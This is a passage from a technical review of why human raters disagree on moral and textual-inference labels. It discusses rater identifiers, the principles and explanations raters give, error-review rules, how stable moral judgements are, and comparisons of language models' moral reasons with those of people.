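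| Added to the text | Gain on new texts, familiar raters | Gain on unfamiliar raters |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Small | Negligible |
| Rater identifier | Much larger | Negligible |
| Both | About the same as the identifier alone | Negligible |

An identifier can't help a model predict a new rater's labels, because it wasn't in the training data. But attributes such as age and gender should help if they are related to how people label texts. A model that has learned how women in their fifties tend to rate comments could apply this to a new rater in that group.

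Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the models were using attributes as a substitute for the identifier. In the offensiveness data, 17 of the 262 raters are white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his attributes alone identify him. The researchers found the largest gains for raters with unique profiles and no consistent gain for those with common ones. They acknowledge that people with rare profiles may also have had experiences that affect their judgement more strongly. But that would not explain why attributes failed to help with unfamiliar raters, so substitution is more likely.

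Ren and colleagues found that knowing who the rater is also helps predict moral labels, but identifiers don't help in every study. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which attributes improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. They leave explaining this conflict to future work. Their own four attributes omit politics, religion and moral outlook, so their results don't rule out an effect of the moral concerns in D3CODE.

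Identifiers also helped the models predict the spread of labels on texts that divided the raters. To be useful for prediction, reasons would have to improve on a model that already accounts for each rater's habits. That is a demanding standard, so some later models combine reasons with identifiers. But a model can use identifiers to predict that rater 72 will be strict about insults without any information about that rater's reasons.

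### Backgrounds and reasons together

Jakobsen and colleagues recorded both raters' backgrounds and their reasons, though not for moral items. Their raters classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their answer. The raters were Black, Latino or white, and each ethnicity was split into a younger and an older group. One person from each of the six groups judged each item.

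The researchers compared highlights only where all six raters had chosen the same label, which left 522 of 1,243 items. On these items, white raters' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's. Young Black raters' highlights overlapped least with the others' in the two sets of reviews, but not in the common-sense questions. One common-sense question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that people could agree on "bus depot" for different reasons, since one might be thinking of "people standing" and another of "a line outside".

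Each item had only one rater per group, so we can't measure how well two young Black raters agree with each other. They may share a distinctive way of highlighting, or they may differ from each other as much as from everyone else. The groups were also hard to define. Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as white in the study's survey. Jakobsen and colleagues excluded raters with such mismatches, along with some whose reported age did not match or who failed an attention check, leaving 744 of the original 929.

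They set aside items with divided labels because they expected people who chose different labels to highlight different words. But a study of disagreement needs to test that expectation, and someone could do so with the published data.

*Morality in the Mundane* has the moral content that these highlights lack. It clusters the reasons given in 3.7 million comments on Reddit posts that asked who was at fault. Scruples leaves this kind of argument out of its labels. But commenters choose which disputes to comment on. If one group mentions loyalty more often than another, it may value loyalty more, or it may just prefer to read about family quarrels. Assigning the same disputes to both groups would remove this problem. D3CODE takes this approach with online comments, having people in all eight regions rate every one.

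### What moved a rater on one item

Even when raters label the same items, a link between group and label does not show why a particular rater chose that label. In one D3CODE comment, the writer asks whether growing American support for adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and theft changes God's law. Most raters in four regions (the Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America, and North America) found it offensive, while most in the other four did not. A rater might object because the comment puts same-sex marriage alongside theft, or because it treats God's law as a subject for argument. These nearly opposite complaints produce the same label, so the regional pattern doesn't show which of them, if either, was common in each region.

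The questionnaire scores have the same limitation. In the example of the father who reads his daughter's messages, Bilal and Emil both worry about the girl's safety and might both score high on care. But Bilal condemns the father and Emil does not, so a high care score is compatible with either label.

Assumed facts are the hardest of the five sources of disagreement to detect from a rater's background. Even if Anna and Dina were the same age, came from the same town and gave identical answers to all 36 statements, they would still choose different labels because they pictured girls of different ages.

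A long record of someone's labels is more informative than a profile. If Emil sided with parents in item after item, a model given his identifier could predict that he would do so again. He might side with them because he gives great weight to children's safety or because he believes parents have authority over their children. The record can distinguish these reasons only if it includes cases where they conflict, such as a parent who orders a child to do something dangerous.

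## Whether raters who agree on a label agree on the reason

The most direct evidence on moral items comes from a 500-item study by Machidon and colleagues, who took 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS. Three raters from a pool of five judged each item, so each person judged 300 on average. The researchers chose short, clear scenarios whose answer seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or wording. Because Hendrycks and colleagues had already discarded scenarios that divided people, some of the agreement on labels comes from the choice of items.

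The form of the reason depended on the part of the benchmark:

| Part | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | The act is wrong or not wrong | If wrong, any of ten principles |
| Deontology (duties) | An excuse for not doing something is reasonable or unreasonable | One of four descriptions: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. For the last two, raters could add any of the ten principles |
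| Justice | An expectation or treatment is reasonable or unreasonable | Deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, or a short explanation of another kind |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two options is better | Free-text explanation |
| Virtue | A person does or does not show a character trait | Free-text explanation |

Machidon and colleagues report that two raters gave the same label in 88.1% of comparisons across all five parts. The overlap in the principles the raters chose was 0.420 for everyday morality and 0.265 for duties.

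### Why 0.881 and 0.420 are on different scales

The overlap figures are averages of the Jaccard index, which Trager and colleagues used for highlights, with principles in place of words. Suppose that a man promises to drive his sister to hospital and goes to a party instead. One rater ticks harm and respectfulness, and another ticks harm and promise-keeping. They share one principle out of the three that at least one of them ticked:

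$$J = \frac{|\{\text{harm}\}|}{|\{\text{harm, respectfulness, promise-keeping}\}|} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Both raters think the man harmed his sister, but they score only 0.33. If the second rater had ticked only harm, the score would be 0.5. An average of 0.420 is therefore compatible with considerable agreement on the main principle. Labels cannot partly match in this way. Machidon and colleagues warn against treating low overlap as a failure, since a harmful act may also be disrespectful or dishonest.

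Raters are also more likely to agree by chance on a label than on a principle. There are only two labels, and the researchers' reported kappa of 0.755 implies that raters would agree on them about 51% of the time by chance. For everyday morality, harm made up 41.3% of the raters' ticks and respectfulness 18.4%. If each rater ticked one principle at random in the overall proportions, two raters would match at least 22% of the time, but probably less than 51%.

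A third difficulty is that Machidon and colleagues do not say how they handled pairs of raters who chose different labels. If one rater answers "wrong" and ticks harm, and the other answers "not wrong" and ticks nothing, the formula gives zero. Including such pairs would count disagreement about the label as disagreement about reasons. If raters agreed on 88.1% of labels in this part too, and half of the shared verdicts were "wrong", excluding these pairs would raise the overlap from 0.420 to about 0.53.

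The gap between 0.881 and 0.420 therefore does not measure how much more people disagree about reasons than about labels. But even if the overlap were 0.53, raters who agree an act is wrong would often tick different principles.

### Reasons from only one side

These overlaps cannot show why raters chose different labels. On everyday-morality items, only raters who answered "wrong" chose principles, so their reasons cannot be compared with those of raters who answered differently.

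There are also few disagreements to study. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If *s* is the share of items that split, then

$$1 - \tfrac{2}{3}s = 0.881$$

so *s* is about 0.18. That is roughly 90 of the 500 items, or 18 in each part if the splits are evenly spread.

The justice items have reasons from raters on both sides, but the reasons nearly repeat the label. Many of these items claim that somebody deserves something. In one, a seller says he deserves good advertising from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three raters found this reasonable and chose "deserved", which does not show whether they were thinking of gratitude, fair exchange or ordinary business custom. "Deserved" and "not deserved" account for 89.3% of the raters' choices in this part. Raters who disagreed on the label would nearly always give different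 reasons too, but only because the form's two questions are almost the same.

The descriptions in the duties part have a milder version of this problem. "Irrelevant" and "morally wrong" both fit a rejected excuse, while "impossible to fulfil" and "morally right" both fit an accepted one. The principles would be more informative, because someone who accepts an excuse might tick beneficence and someone who rejects it might tick promise-keeping. But raters could tick principles only if they had described the case as morally right or wrong, and their most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9%. So few of the roughly 18 divided items probably have principles from both sides.

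Machidon and colleagues set aside the free-text explanations for later analysis, but these may be the most useful part of the data for studying disagreement. They cover 200 items, and every rater was supposed to write one regardless of the label.

All five raters have a broadly Central European background. Raters from more varied backgrounds might choose more varied principles and so overlap less. With only five raters, one person's habits can also affect the average. If they shared the work evenly, each rater belonged to two fifths of all the pairs, so one who ticked respectfulness very freely could noticeably lower the average.

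### People and language models

Machidon and colleagues gave the same questions to seven language models. Three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, were leading commercial models of 2025. The other four were open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from GaMS, a Gemma-based family adapted for Slovene.

The commercial models matched the raters' majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. On the rough estimate above, an individual rater matched it about 94% of the time, counting that rater's own vote in the majority. The 88.1% figure measures agreement between raters rather than with the majority, so it isn't directly comparable to the models' figures.

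The next table shows how well reasons matched within and between groups. The first two rows are Jaccard overlaps, and the last two are the share of pairs that made the same choice.

| Reason | Two raters | Two commercial models | Two open models | A rater and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
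| Description of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

Machidon and colleagues stress that the commercial models agree with one another far more than they agree with people. It is fairer to compare the models' agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and the two are fairly close. A rater and a model overlap by 0.350 on everyday morality, compared with 0.420 for two raters, and the gap on duties is only 0.03.

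The models departed from the raters in a consistent direction, toward "morally wrong", which is better evidence of a difference. In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three raters and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the raters called it irrelevant, since stealing a car does not cancel the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong". Both answers are defensible because the theft is both wrong and irrelevant, but the form allowed only one. The models' choice is harder to defend in a second item, where someone who should walk the dog soon refuses because he walked it yesterday. The raters all chose "irrelevant", but several models chose "morally wrong", although there is nothing immoral about having walked a dog. Across the duties items, "morally wrong" made up 57.0% of the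 commercial models' choices and 55.8% of the open models'.

The models also cited promise-keeping, the raters' most common principle for duties (26.9% of ticks), much less than the raters did. For everyday morality, the commercial models cited respectfulness more often than the raters did (25.7% against 18.4%). These totals can hide differences on individual items, because two groups could each cite harm in 40% of their ticks without ever citing it for the same scenario.

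*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and, depending on the version, stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of people (125 and 742) and five language models from 2024 and 2025 rated the doctor's character and four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. Everyone rated every motive on a six-point scale, whether or not they admired the doctor, which avoids the problem of having reasons from only one side. Unlike a tick, a motive rating records degree, though it is not a direct answer to why the rater judged the doctor as they did.

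People and models both rated a doctor's character higher when the doctor reported the fraud. In the smaller human sample, reporting raised the character rating by 1.23 points and the hostility rating by 0.66, but did not change the rating for wanting to help others (−0.01). In all five models, reporting raised the rating for wanting to help by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and hostility changed little or inconsistently. People apparently admired the whistleblower but suspected a grudge, and this suspicion was mostly absent from the models' ratings.

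The study also found a modest association between people's reasons and their verdicts. Those who saw more hostility in the doctor gave lower character ratings (coefficient −0.13 to −0.15). The association was significantly weaker in four of the five models, perhaps partly because many of the models' ratings were near the top of the scale. Wu and Dreher point out that people gave both ratings in the same response, so the association does not show whether suspecting a grudge lowered their opinion of the doctor or a low opinion made them suspect a grudge.

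### Explanation types in textual inference

Researchers have compared reasons in more detail for textual inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *LiTEx* (2025) introduced a scheme for sorting free-text explanations into eight types. Six types rely on the sentences themselves, and the other two rely on knowledge of the world.

| Type | What the explanation relies on |
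|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether both sentences refer to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change of sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms or opposites |
| Pragmatic | What a speaker implies or takes for granted |
| Absence of mention | Information that the first sentence doesn't give |
| Logical conflict | Claims that can't both be true, or words such as "only" and "none" |
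| Factual knowledge | Common facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms and likely causes, such as what people wear to funerals |

*LiTEx* sorted explanations by type for 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with one settled label and three explanations for it. On 613 items (61.2%), the explanations included more than one type. The share was 78% when the label was "follows" but 48% when it was "neither", probably because most people explain "neither" by pointing out that the text doesn't include the information. The explanations were collected after the labels were settled, so people who had chosen the label themselves might have reasoned in fewer ways.

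Hong and colleagues applied the same scheme to joint explanations from VariErr and from LiveNLI, the dataset Jiang and colleagues collected. A trained student assigned one type to every explanation, and a second student who checked 100 from each dataset mostly agreed (kappa of 0.79 and 0.83). The researchers then took four raters from each dataset and calculated how often two of them gave the same type of explanation for each way the four had split on the label.

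| Split on the label | Same type, VariErr | Same type, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

These averages combine pairs who agreed on the label with pairs who did not, but a rough calculation can separate them. On a three-to-one item, three of the six possible pairs share a label. If those pairs gave the same type of explanation 76% of the time, as in VariErr's unanimous items, the other three pairs must have matched 44% of the time to give the average of 0.60. The same calculation gives 46% for the two-to-two items and 45% for the last row. In VariErr, then, raters who disagreed on the label were much less likely to give the same type of explanation (about 45% against 76%). In LiveNLI the difference is smaller, with estimates of 50% to 59% against 62%, and each row covers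 only 23 to 40 items.

The calculation probably exaggerates the difference. Items that divide raters may also allow more kinds of explanation, so raters who agree on a label for these items may give matching reasons less often than they would on unanimous items. Even so, the VariErr figures are the best evidence here that reasons can differ where labels differ, though they don't cover moral judgements.

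Hong and colleagues also found that raters who gave the same type of explanation usually chose the same label, while raters who chose the same label agreed less often on the type of explanation. They conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. Part of this pattern comes from the scheme, because "absence of mention" goes mostly with "neither". Two raters who both use that explanation will therefore tend to share a label, just as two people who choose "deserved" will both have called the claim reasonable.

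The types can also make similar reasons look different. In one item, the first sentence gives an official's phone number, and the second gives the same number with another area code. Two raters noticed this difference but described it in ways that count as different types. One wrote that the two numbers did not match, which counts as logical conflict, and the other wrote that the official could be reached at a different number, which counts as semantic. A third rater considered that the official might have several numbers but thought the listed one was probably his only contact. This is a different reason, and it counts as inferential knowledge.

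Some differences between raters come from habit. One LiveNLI rater relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%, on the same set of items. Two such raters may often give different types of explanation without disagreeing about any particular item. Moral raters could have similar habits, such as describing every wrong as a form of harm. A researcher could estimate the effect of habit by comparing each rater's reasons on an item with the reasons that rater usually gives.

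### The same rater on a text and a photograph

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) counted how often judgments shared both a label and a reason, only a label, only a reason, or neither. It used 225 sentences, each paired with a photograph and a written caption. Five raters judged whether each sentence followed from the caption, and later judged the same sentence against the photograph, giving a label and an explanation each time.

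The researchers examined 170 items on which the amount or pattern of disagreement changed between the caption and the photograph. Each item had five raters, and each rater gave a pair of explanations, for 850 pairs in total.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

The other 31 pairs were too brief or vague to classify. In 14 cases, a rater changed the label but kept the reason. One of these raters had to judge whether a scene was in Colorado. For the caption, the rater wrote that it could be Colorado and chose "neither". For the photograph, the rater wrote that there was no evidence it was Colorado and chose "contradicts". The reason was the same both times, but the rater applied a different standard for the label. Emil would do the same if he thought a father's snooping equally bad in two scenarios but called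 only one of them "wrong".

Among the pairs that could be classified, the reason changed in 97% of those where the label changed and in 40% of those where it stayed the same. For example, one rater said both times that the sentence was false, but the reason with the caption was that the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and the reason with the photograph was that her parents weren't there.

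The count of 14 does not show that two people who disagree rarely share a reason. A photograph gives raters new evidence, so they naturally cite different things when they see it, whereas two raters who disagree about a caption have read the same words. Riedler and colleagues also used a finer classification than the eight explanation types. They counted two reasons as the same only if they depended on the same underlying consideration, while two explanations can both count as "absence of mention" even when they concern different missing facts. This may partly explain why only 3% of label changes came with the same reason here, when the estimate for disagreeing raters in VariErr was about 45%.

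The same data could be used to compare raters with one another. One sentence describes a hunter posing with his dog. All five raters chose "neither" when they compared it with the caption, which mentions only a man, a gun and a dog. When they compared it with the photograph, two chose "neither", two chose "contradicts" and one chose "follows". The rater who chose "follows" wrote that the man was hunting. A rater who chose "contradicts" wrote that he was clearly shooting, not posing. These two raters had focused on different words in the sentence, which the labels alone would not show.

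## Using reasons to tell error from real disagreement

When two raters give different labels and explain why, both may have good reasons, or one may have made a mistake. Researchers who want to keep real disagreement and discard mistakes have to tell them apart. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked the raters to do this themselves by reviewing all the explanations, including their own, at least a month after writing them.

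### Two rounds of judgement

Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author did all the rating. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), who trained models on the data, list the raters in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* as three Chinese students in their twenties and a 33-year-old German postdoc.

In the first round, each rater labeled 500 sentence pairs as "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". The pairs came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed. Raters could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This took about 26 hours per person and produced 1,933 explanations.

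In the second round, the raters saw every label and explanation for each item, without the raters' names, and said whether each explanation made sense for its label. They could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if none of the raters who chose it still says "yes" to their own explanation. The other raters' answers do not affect this decision.

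In one item, the premise is that little effort went into converting local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four raters chose "contradicts", but one also chose "follows" and wrote, "Both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand." This explanation has nothing to do with the Jesuits, so the rater probably had another item in mind. Everyone, including the rater who wrote it, rejected it in the second round, and "follows" was counted as an error.

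A second item is harder to classify. In its first sentence, a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in its second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "contradicts" because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others chose "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price. In the second round, the first rater withdrew their explanation, although two of the other three raters accepted it. The rule counts this label as an error too, but the rater had just read the point about the lowest price and may have found it convincing. The rule does not distinguish a slip from a change of mind in response to an argument.

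The table shows how many explanations and labels remained. "Peers" are the other three raters, and an explanation passes if at least two of them accept it.

| Label | Explanations | Author still accepts | Peers accept | Labels on items | Labels counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 554 | 467 | 446 | 263 | 53 |
| Neither | 977 | 916 | 859 | 403 | 23 |
| Contradicts | 402 | 329 | 296 | 212 | 53 |
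| Total | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 | 878 | 129 |

Raters withdrew 221 of their own explanations (11.4%), and 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) counted as errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that raters identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, but that can't follow from their rule, because 129 label errors can affect at most 129 items. The 188 are probably the items on which a rater withdrew at least one explanation, even if the label did not count as an error.

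Most of the variation in labels remained after raters reviewed their own explanations. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that peers accepted raised alpha to 0.69. Raters and their peers also disagreed about which explanations to keep. For the label "neither", peers rejected 92 explanations that the raters who wrote them still accepted.

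The rule is also stricter with unpopular labels. It keeps a label if any one of its supporters stands by their explanation, so a label with more supporters is more likely to be kept. If each rater independently withdrew 11.4% of explanations, the rule would drop a label with one supporter 11.4% of the time, but a label with three supporters only about 0.15% of the time. On a moral item, a rater with an unusual but considered view would often be the only supporter of a label.

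### How much the explanations help

Reading explanations is slow, so it matters whether researchers could find the same errors from the labels alone. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this by ranking the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 when every error comes before every valid label and 14.7 for a random order.

Ranking labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them scored 40.8. Ranking them by how few peer approvals their explanations had received scored 46.5, a modest improvement. The best method scored 50.4 without using the explanations, by combining the count of raters with a program that tracked how easily a small language model learned each label. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was given the explanations but scored only 31.3.

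Explanations may be more useful for finding errors than these results suggest, because the comparison favours counting supporters. The rule itself makes labels with few supporters more likely to fail. Researchers also needed the explanations to decide which labels were errors, since the raters were reviewing explanations rather than bare labels.

For LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues recruited 48 native English speakers, collected at least ten responses per item, and checked the explanations for mistakes themselves instead of returning them to the raters. They found six misreadings, or 0.4% of the explanations, while raters in VariErr withdrew 11.4% of theirs. The gap mostly reflects different standards, because a researcher looking for misreadings will accept a weak argument that the rater who wrote it might later reject.

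LiveNLI also shows why an unusual label is poor evidence of a mistake. Jiang and colleagues included 12 items on which all five earlier raters had agreed. The new raters disagreed even about these, and gave legitimate explanations for labels that differed from the original. Researchers often use such items to screen out careless raters, but Jiang and colleagues found that this filter did not work on their data.

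On 28 of the 122 items, raters disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. One item says that most pundits side with the journalist George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. Raters had to judge the claim that he has a very large following among pundits because of this position. Some considered whether the following was very large, and one noted that "most" could mean two pundits out of three. Others assumed it was and considered whether his position on air strikes was the reason. None of them had misread the text. The same can happen with a moral item. In the messages example, one rater might judge whether the father may read his daughter's messages at all, and another whether he may read them secretly.

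Neither dataset shows that the explanations are the real reasons for the labels. Chew and colleagues describe the explanations in VariErr as capturing reasoning at the time of labelling rather than retrospective rationalisation. They are right about the timing, but an explanation given together with a label can still be a rationalisation. The second round does not rule this out, because it tests whether an explanation supports its label, and a good rationalisation would pass that test.

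### A second round for the messages item

Suppose the five raters of the messages item return after a month and review one another's explanations. This would work well for the careless rater who wrote, "Wrong, he's just being nosy." On a second reading, they would probably see that the explanation contradicts the item and withdraw it.

It might also reveal the disagreement about the girl's age. When Anna reads that Dina pictured a nine-year-old, she may realize that she had pictured a teenager. She could then reasonably answer "I don't know" about her own explanation, since the item doesn't give an age. If no other rater had chosen "wrong", the rule would count her label as an error, even though her judgement was sound for the girl she had imagined.

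The main difficulty is with Emil, who thinks that keeping a predator away matters more than the girl's privacy. Carmen has to say whether this explanation makes sense for the label "not wrong". If she asks whether the conclusion follows from what Emil believes, she should answer "yes". But she might answer "no" because she thinks his priorities are mistaken. If Anna and Bilal did the same, three of Emil's four peers would reject his explanation. The peer review would then repeat the majority vote on the label, but take many more hours of work.

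People seem to make this mistake even when values are not involved. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with. This bias is probably stronger on moral items, where accepting an explanation can feel like endorsing it. In the preprint item, two peers accepted an explanation for a label that neither had chosen, so raters can overcome the bias.

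A related problem arises when raters have different thresholds for calling an act wrong. In another version of the example, Emil says the father owes his daughter an apology, but Emil keeps the word "wrong" for worse things. To a rater with a lower threshold, an act that calls for an apology is wrong by definition, so Emil's explanation seems to contradict his label. That rater could reject the explanation as a slip without objecting to Emil's values.

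It would help to ask raters two questions in the second round: whether the explanation would support the label if its claims were true, and whether they accept those claims. Carmen could answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, which would record a disagreement instead of an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let only the rater who gave a label disqualify it, a rule that also prevents Emil's peers from disqualifying his. But the rule relies on the assumption that raters who change their minds have noticed a mistake, and people often change their moral judgements for no apparent reason.

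### People who disagree with themselves

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save several people by causing one person's death, for example by directing poisonous gas away from a room with five workers and into a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

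On an average dilemma, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for the gas dilemma. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma. When 241 participants returned for a third session, 12% switched sides on an average dilemma.

Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. People who change their minds for a good reason should usually keep the new view, but participants who switched between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again. After the third session, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. Those who said yes accounted for less than a fifth of the switches.

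People also change their answers to moral statements that are simpler than these unusual and deliberately difficult dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a thesis that uses the same dilemma data, also analyses the responses of 127 people who had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times for another study. Depending on the moral foundation, 13% to 20% of responses changed sides over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. These intervals are long enough for some people to have genuinely changed their views.

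Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured shorter-term changes on choices closer to those in moral datasets. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on features such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people saw the same six pairs of patients twice per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their own more common choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three pairs that divided them, and 1% of the time or less on the three uncontroversial pairs. The software asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in under 2% of cases, so they were rarely correcting accidental clicks.

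Participants departed from their usual choice most often when they valued the two patients about equally, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's other choices. Participants also took longer over these departures. This fits the disagreement about weight between Carmen and Emil. Someone who finds privacy and safety almost equally important may side with the father on Monday and the daughter on Thursday without misreading anything or changing any principle.

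If people disagree with themselves, their stable values cannot explain all of their disagreement with others. Let *D* be the chance that two random people choose differently, and *W* the chance that one person chooses differently on two occasions. If each person has a fixed tendency to choose one side, then

$$\text{share of disagreement due to stable differences} = 1 - \frac{W}{D}$$

On one kidney pair, participants chose the first patient 63.2% of the time, so *D* is 2 × 0.632 × 0.368, or about 0.47. They departed from their own usual choice 14.2% of the time, so *W* is between 0.14 and 0.24, depending on how evenly the departures were spread among participants. Stable differences between people therefore account for between half and 70% of the disagreement on this pair, and the rest comes from individuals varying in their own choices.

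Reasons given with each label might explain some of the remainder. If Emil thinks of the predator in one session and of his daughter's trust in the next, his explanation could change along with his label. The studies by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and by Boerstler and colleagues recorded choices but not explanations at each session, so their data can't show how often this happens.

Unstable judgements also affect a second round like the one in VariErr. If 14% of raters would switch sides within about a week, some will withdraw a moral label after a month because they happen to lean the other way that day. Researchers could separate this from error by asking for the label a third time, since a rater who had corrected a slip should not return to the original label.

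### Missing information in legal cases

Disagreement can also come from the material raters receive. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Many applicants claimed violations of several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so there were 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction.

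The facts of a case averaged 2,764 words. One expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, and they often chose different passages. The average kappa between their highlights was 0.24, and only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4.

Xu and colleagues combined earlier classifications of disagreement into six sources, three in the data and three in the raters. They then looked for measurable signs of each source and compared the experts' agreement on pairs with and without each sign.

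| Source of disagreement | Sign that the researchers measured | Average kappa with the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ambiguity in the law | The judges were divided | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| | The court had listed the case as important | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Unclear writing | Number of paragraphs | Agreement fell as the number rose (r = −0.27) | |
| Missing context | The court's database omitted the claim | 0.09 | 0.28 |
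| | The claim concerned the right to a fair trial | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Carelessness or software problems | None | – | – |
| Personal opinion and experience | Different predictions | Unclear | |
| | Different familiarity with the case | No significant difference | |
| Change over time in a rater or in the law | None | – | – |

Missing context had the clearest effect. The court's database often omits an applicant's secondary claims, and the researchers had to add them by hand. The experts said they needed to know whether a claim was main or secondary. For claims about the right to a fair trial, they also needed to know which part of the right was at issue, because the article has many parts. Like Anna and Dina, the experts were filling in details the task had left out.

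Agreement on secondary claims may also be low because the facts of a case probably include less about a minor complaint, which gives the experts fewer obvious passages to highlight. One expert found nothing relevant for six of the 76 pairs, and the other found nothing for three of the same six. Xu and colleagues could test the two explanations by repeating the task after telling the experts which claims were secondary.

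Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether experts' reasons differ where their labels differ. They write that, surprisingly, the experts' highlights agreed more when their predictions differed (0.34) than when they matched (0.23). The experts suggested that they had picked the same facts and interpreted them differently. But in the paper's description of the method, the higher figure is for pairs with the *same* prediction, which would be the expected result. Readers would have to recalculate the figures from the published data to tell which account is correct.

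### Asking for a number instead of a reason

When the missing or disputed fact is a number, researchers can ask raters where their verdict would change. For *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, May, Flek and Welch (2024) took 898 statements from Commonsense NormBank that contained numbers, each with a verdict such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong". They asked 30 workers on Mechanical Turk to replace the number with the full range over which the verdict would hold. Each statement received three to six responses.

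One statement calls it ethical to buy alcohol for a 25-year-old brother. One rater gave the age range as "18 to infinity" and another as "20 to infinity". An ordinary dataset would show complete agreement because both accept the verdict for a 25-year-old, but they would disagree about a 19-year-old. The ranges show this without any explanation from the raters. This age cut-off differs from a rater's threshold for calling an act "wrong", though that threshold may help determine where the cut-off falls.

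The average overlap between two raters' ranges was 0.39 on the Jaccard index, with the middle half of the scores between 0.12 and 0.83. This is a poor measure of how far their cut-offs differ. For the statement that it's not okay to offer $1,500 less than a car is worth, one rater gave a range of $1,000 to $2,000 and another gave $1,000 to infinity. Both start objecting at $1,000, but their overlap depends on the number that replaces infinity in the calculation. The overlap is 1 if that number is $2,000 and 0.11 if it is $10,000. The first rater would presumably also object to an offer $3,000 too low. May and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict may still hold outside the range a rater gives. For many statements, only the lower end is a meaningful cut-off.

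On the messages item, raters could give the ages at which it would be wrong for the father to read his daughter's messages. Anna and Dina might both answer "13 to 17", which would show that they agree about teenagers and had only pictured girls of different ages. Asking for ages is similar to changing the girl's age in the item and asking again, except that raters have to predict their own verdicts. A rater who answers "13 to 17" might still side with the father when the item describes a particular 14-year-old.

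The method has more trouble telling Carmen and Emil apart. May and colleagues told raters to enter −1 if they disagreed with the verdict or if the number could not be changed, and 16% of responses were −1. One statement was that it is wrong to play Russian roulette after doing so on one's birthday for the past three years. A rater who entered −1 might approve of Russian roulette, but more likely thinks it is wrong no matter how many years it has gone on. Carmen could enter −1 because she believes the girl has a right to privacy at any age, and Emil could enter it because he doesn't think the father did anything wrong.

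## Experiments on whether people can state the principle behind a moral judgement

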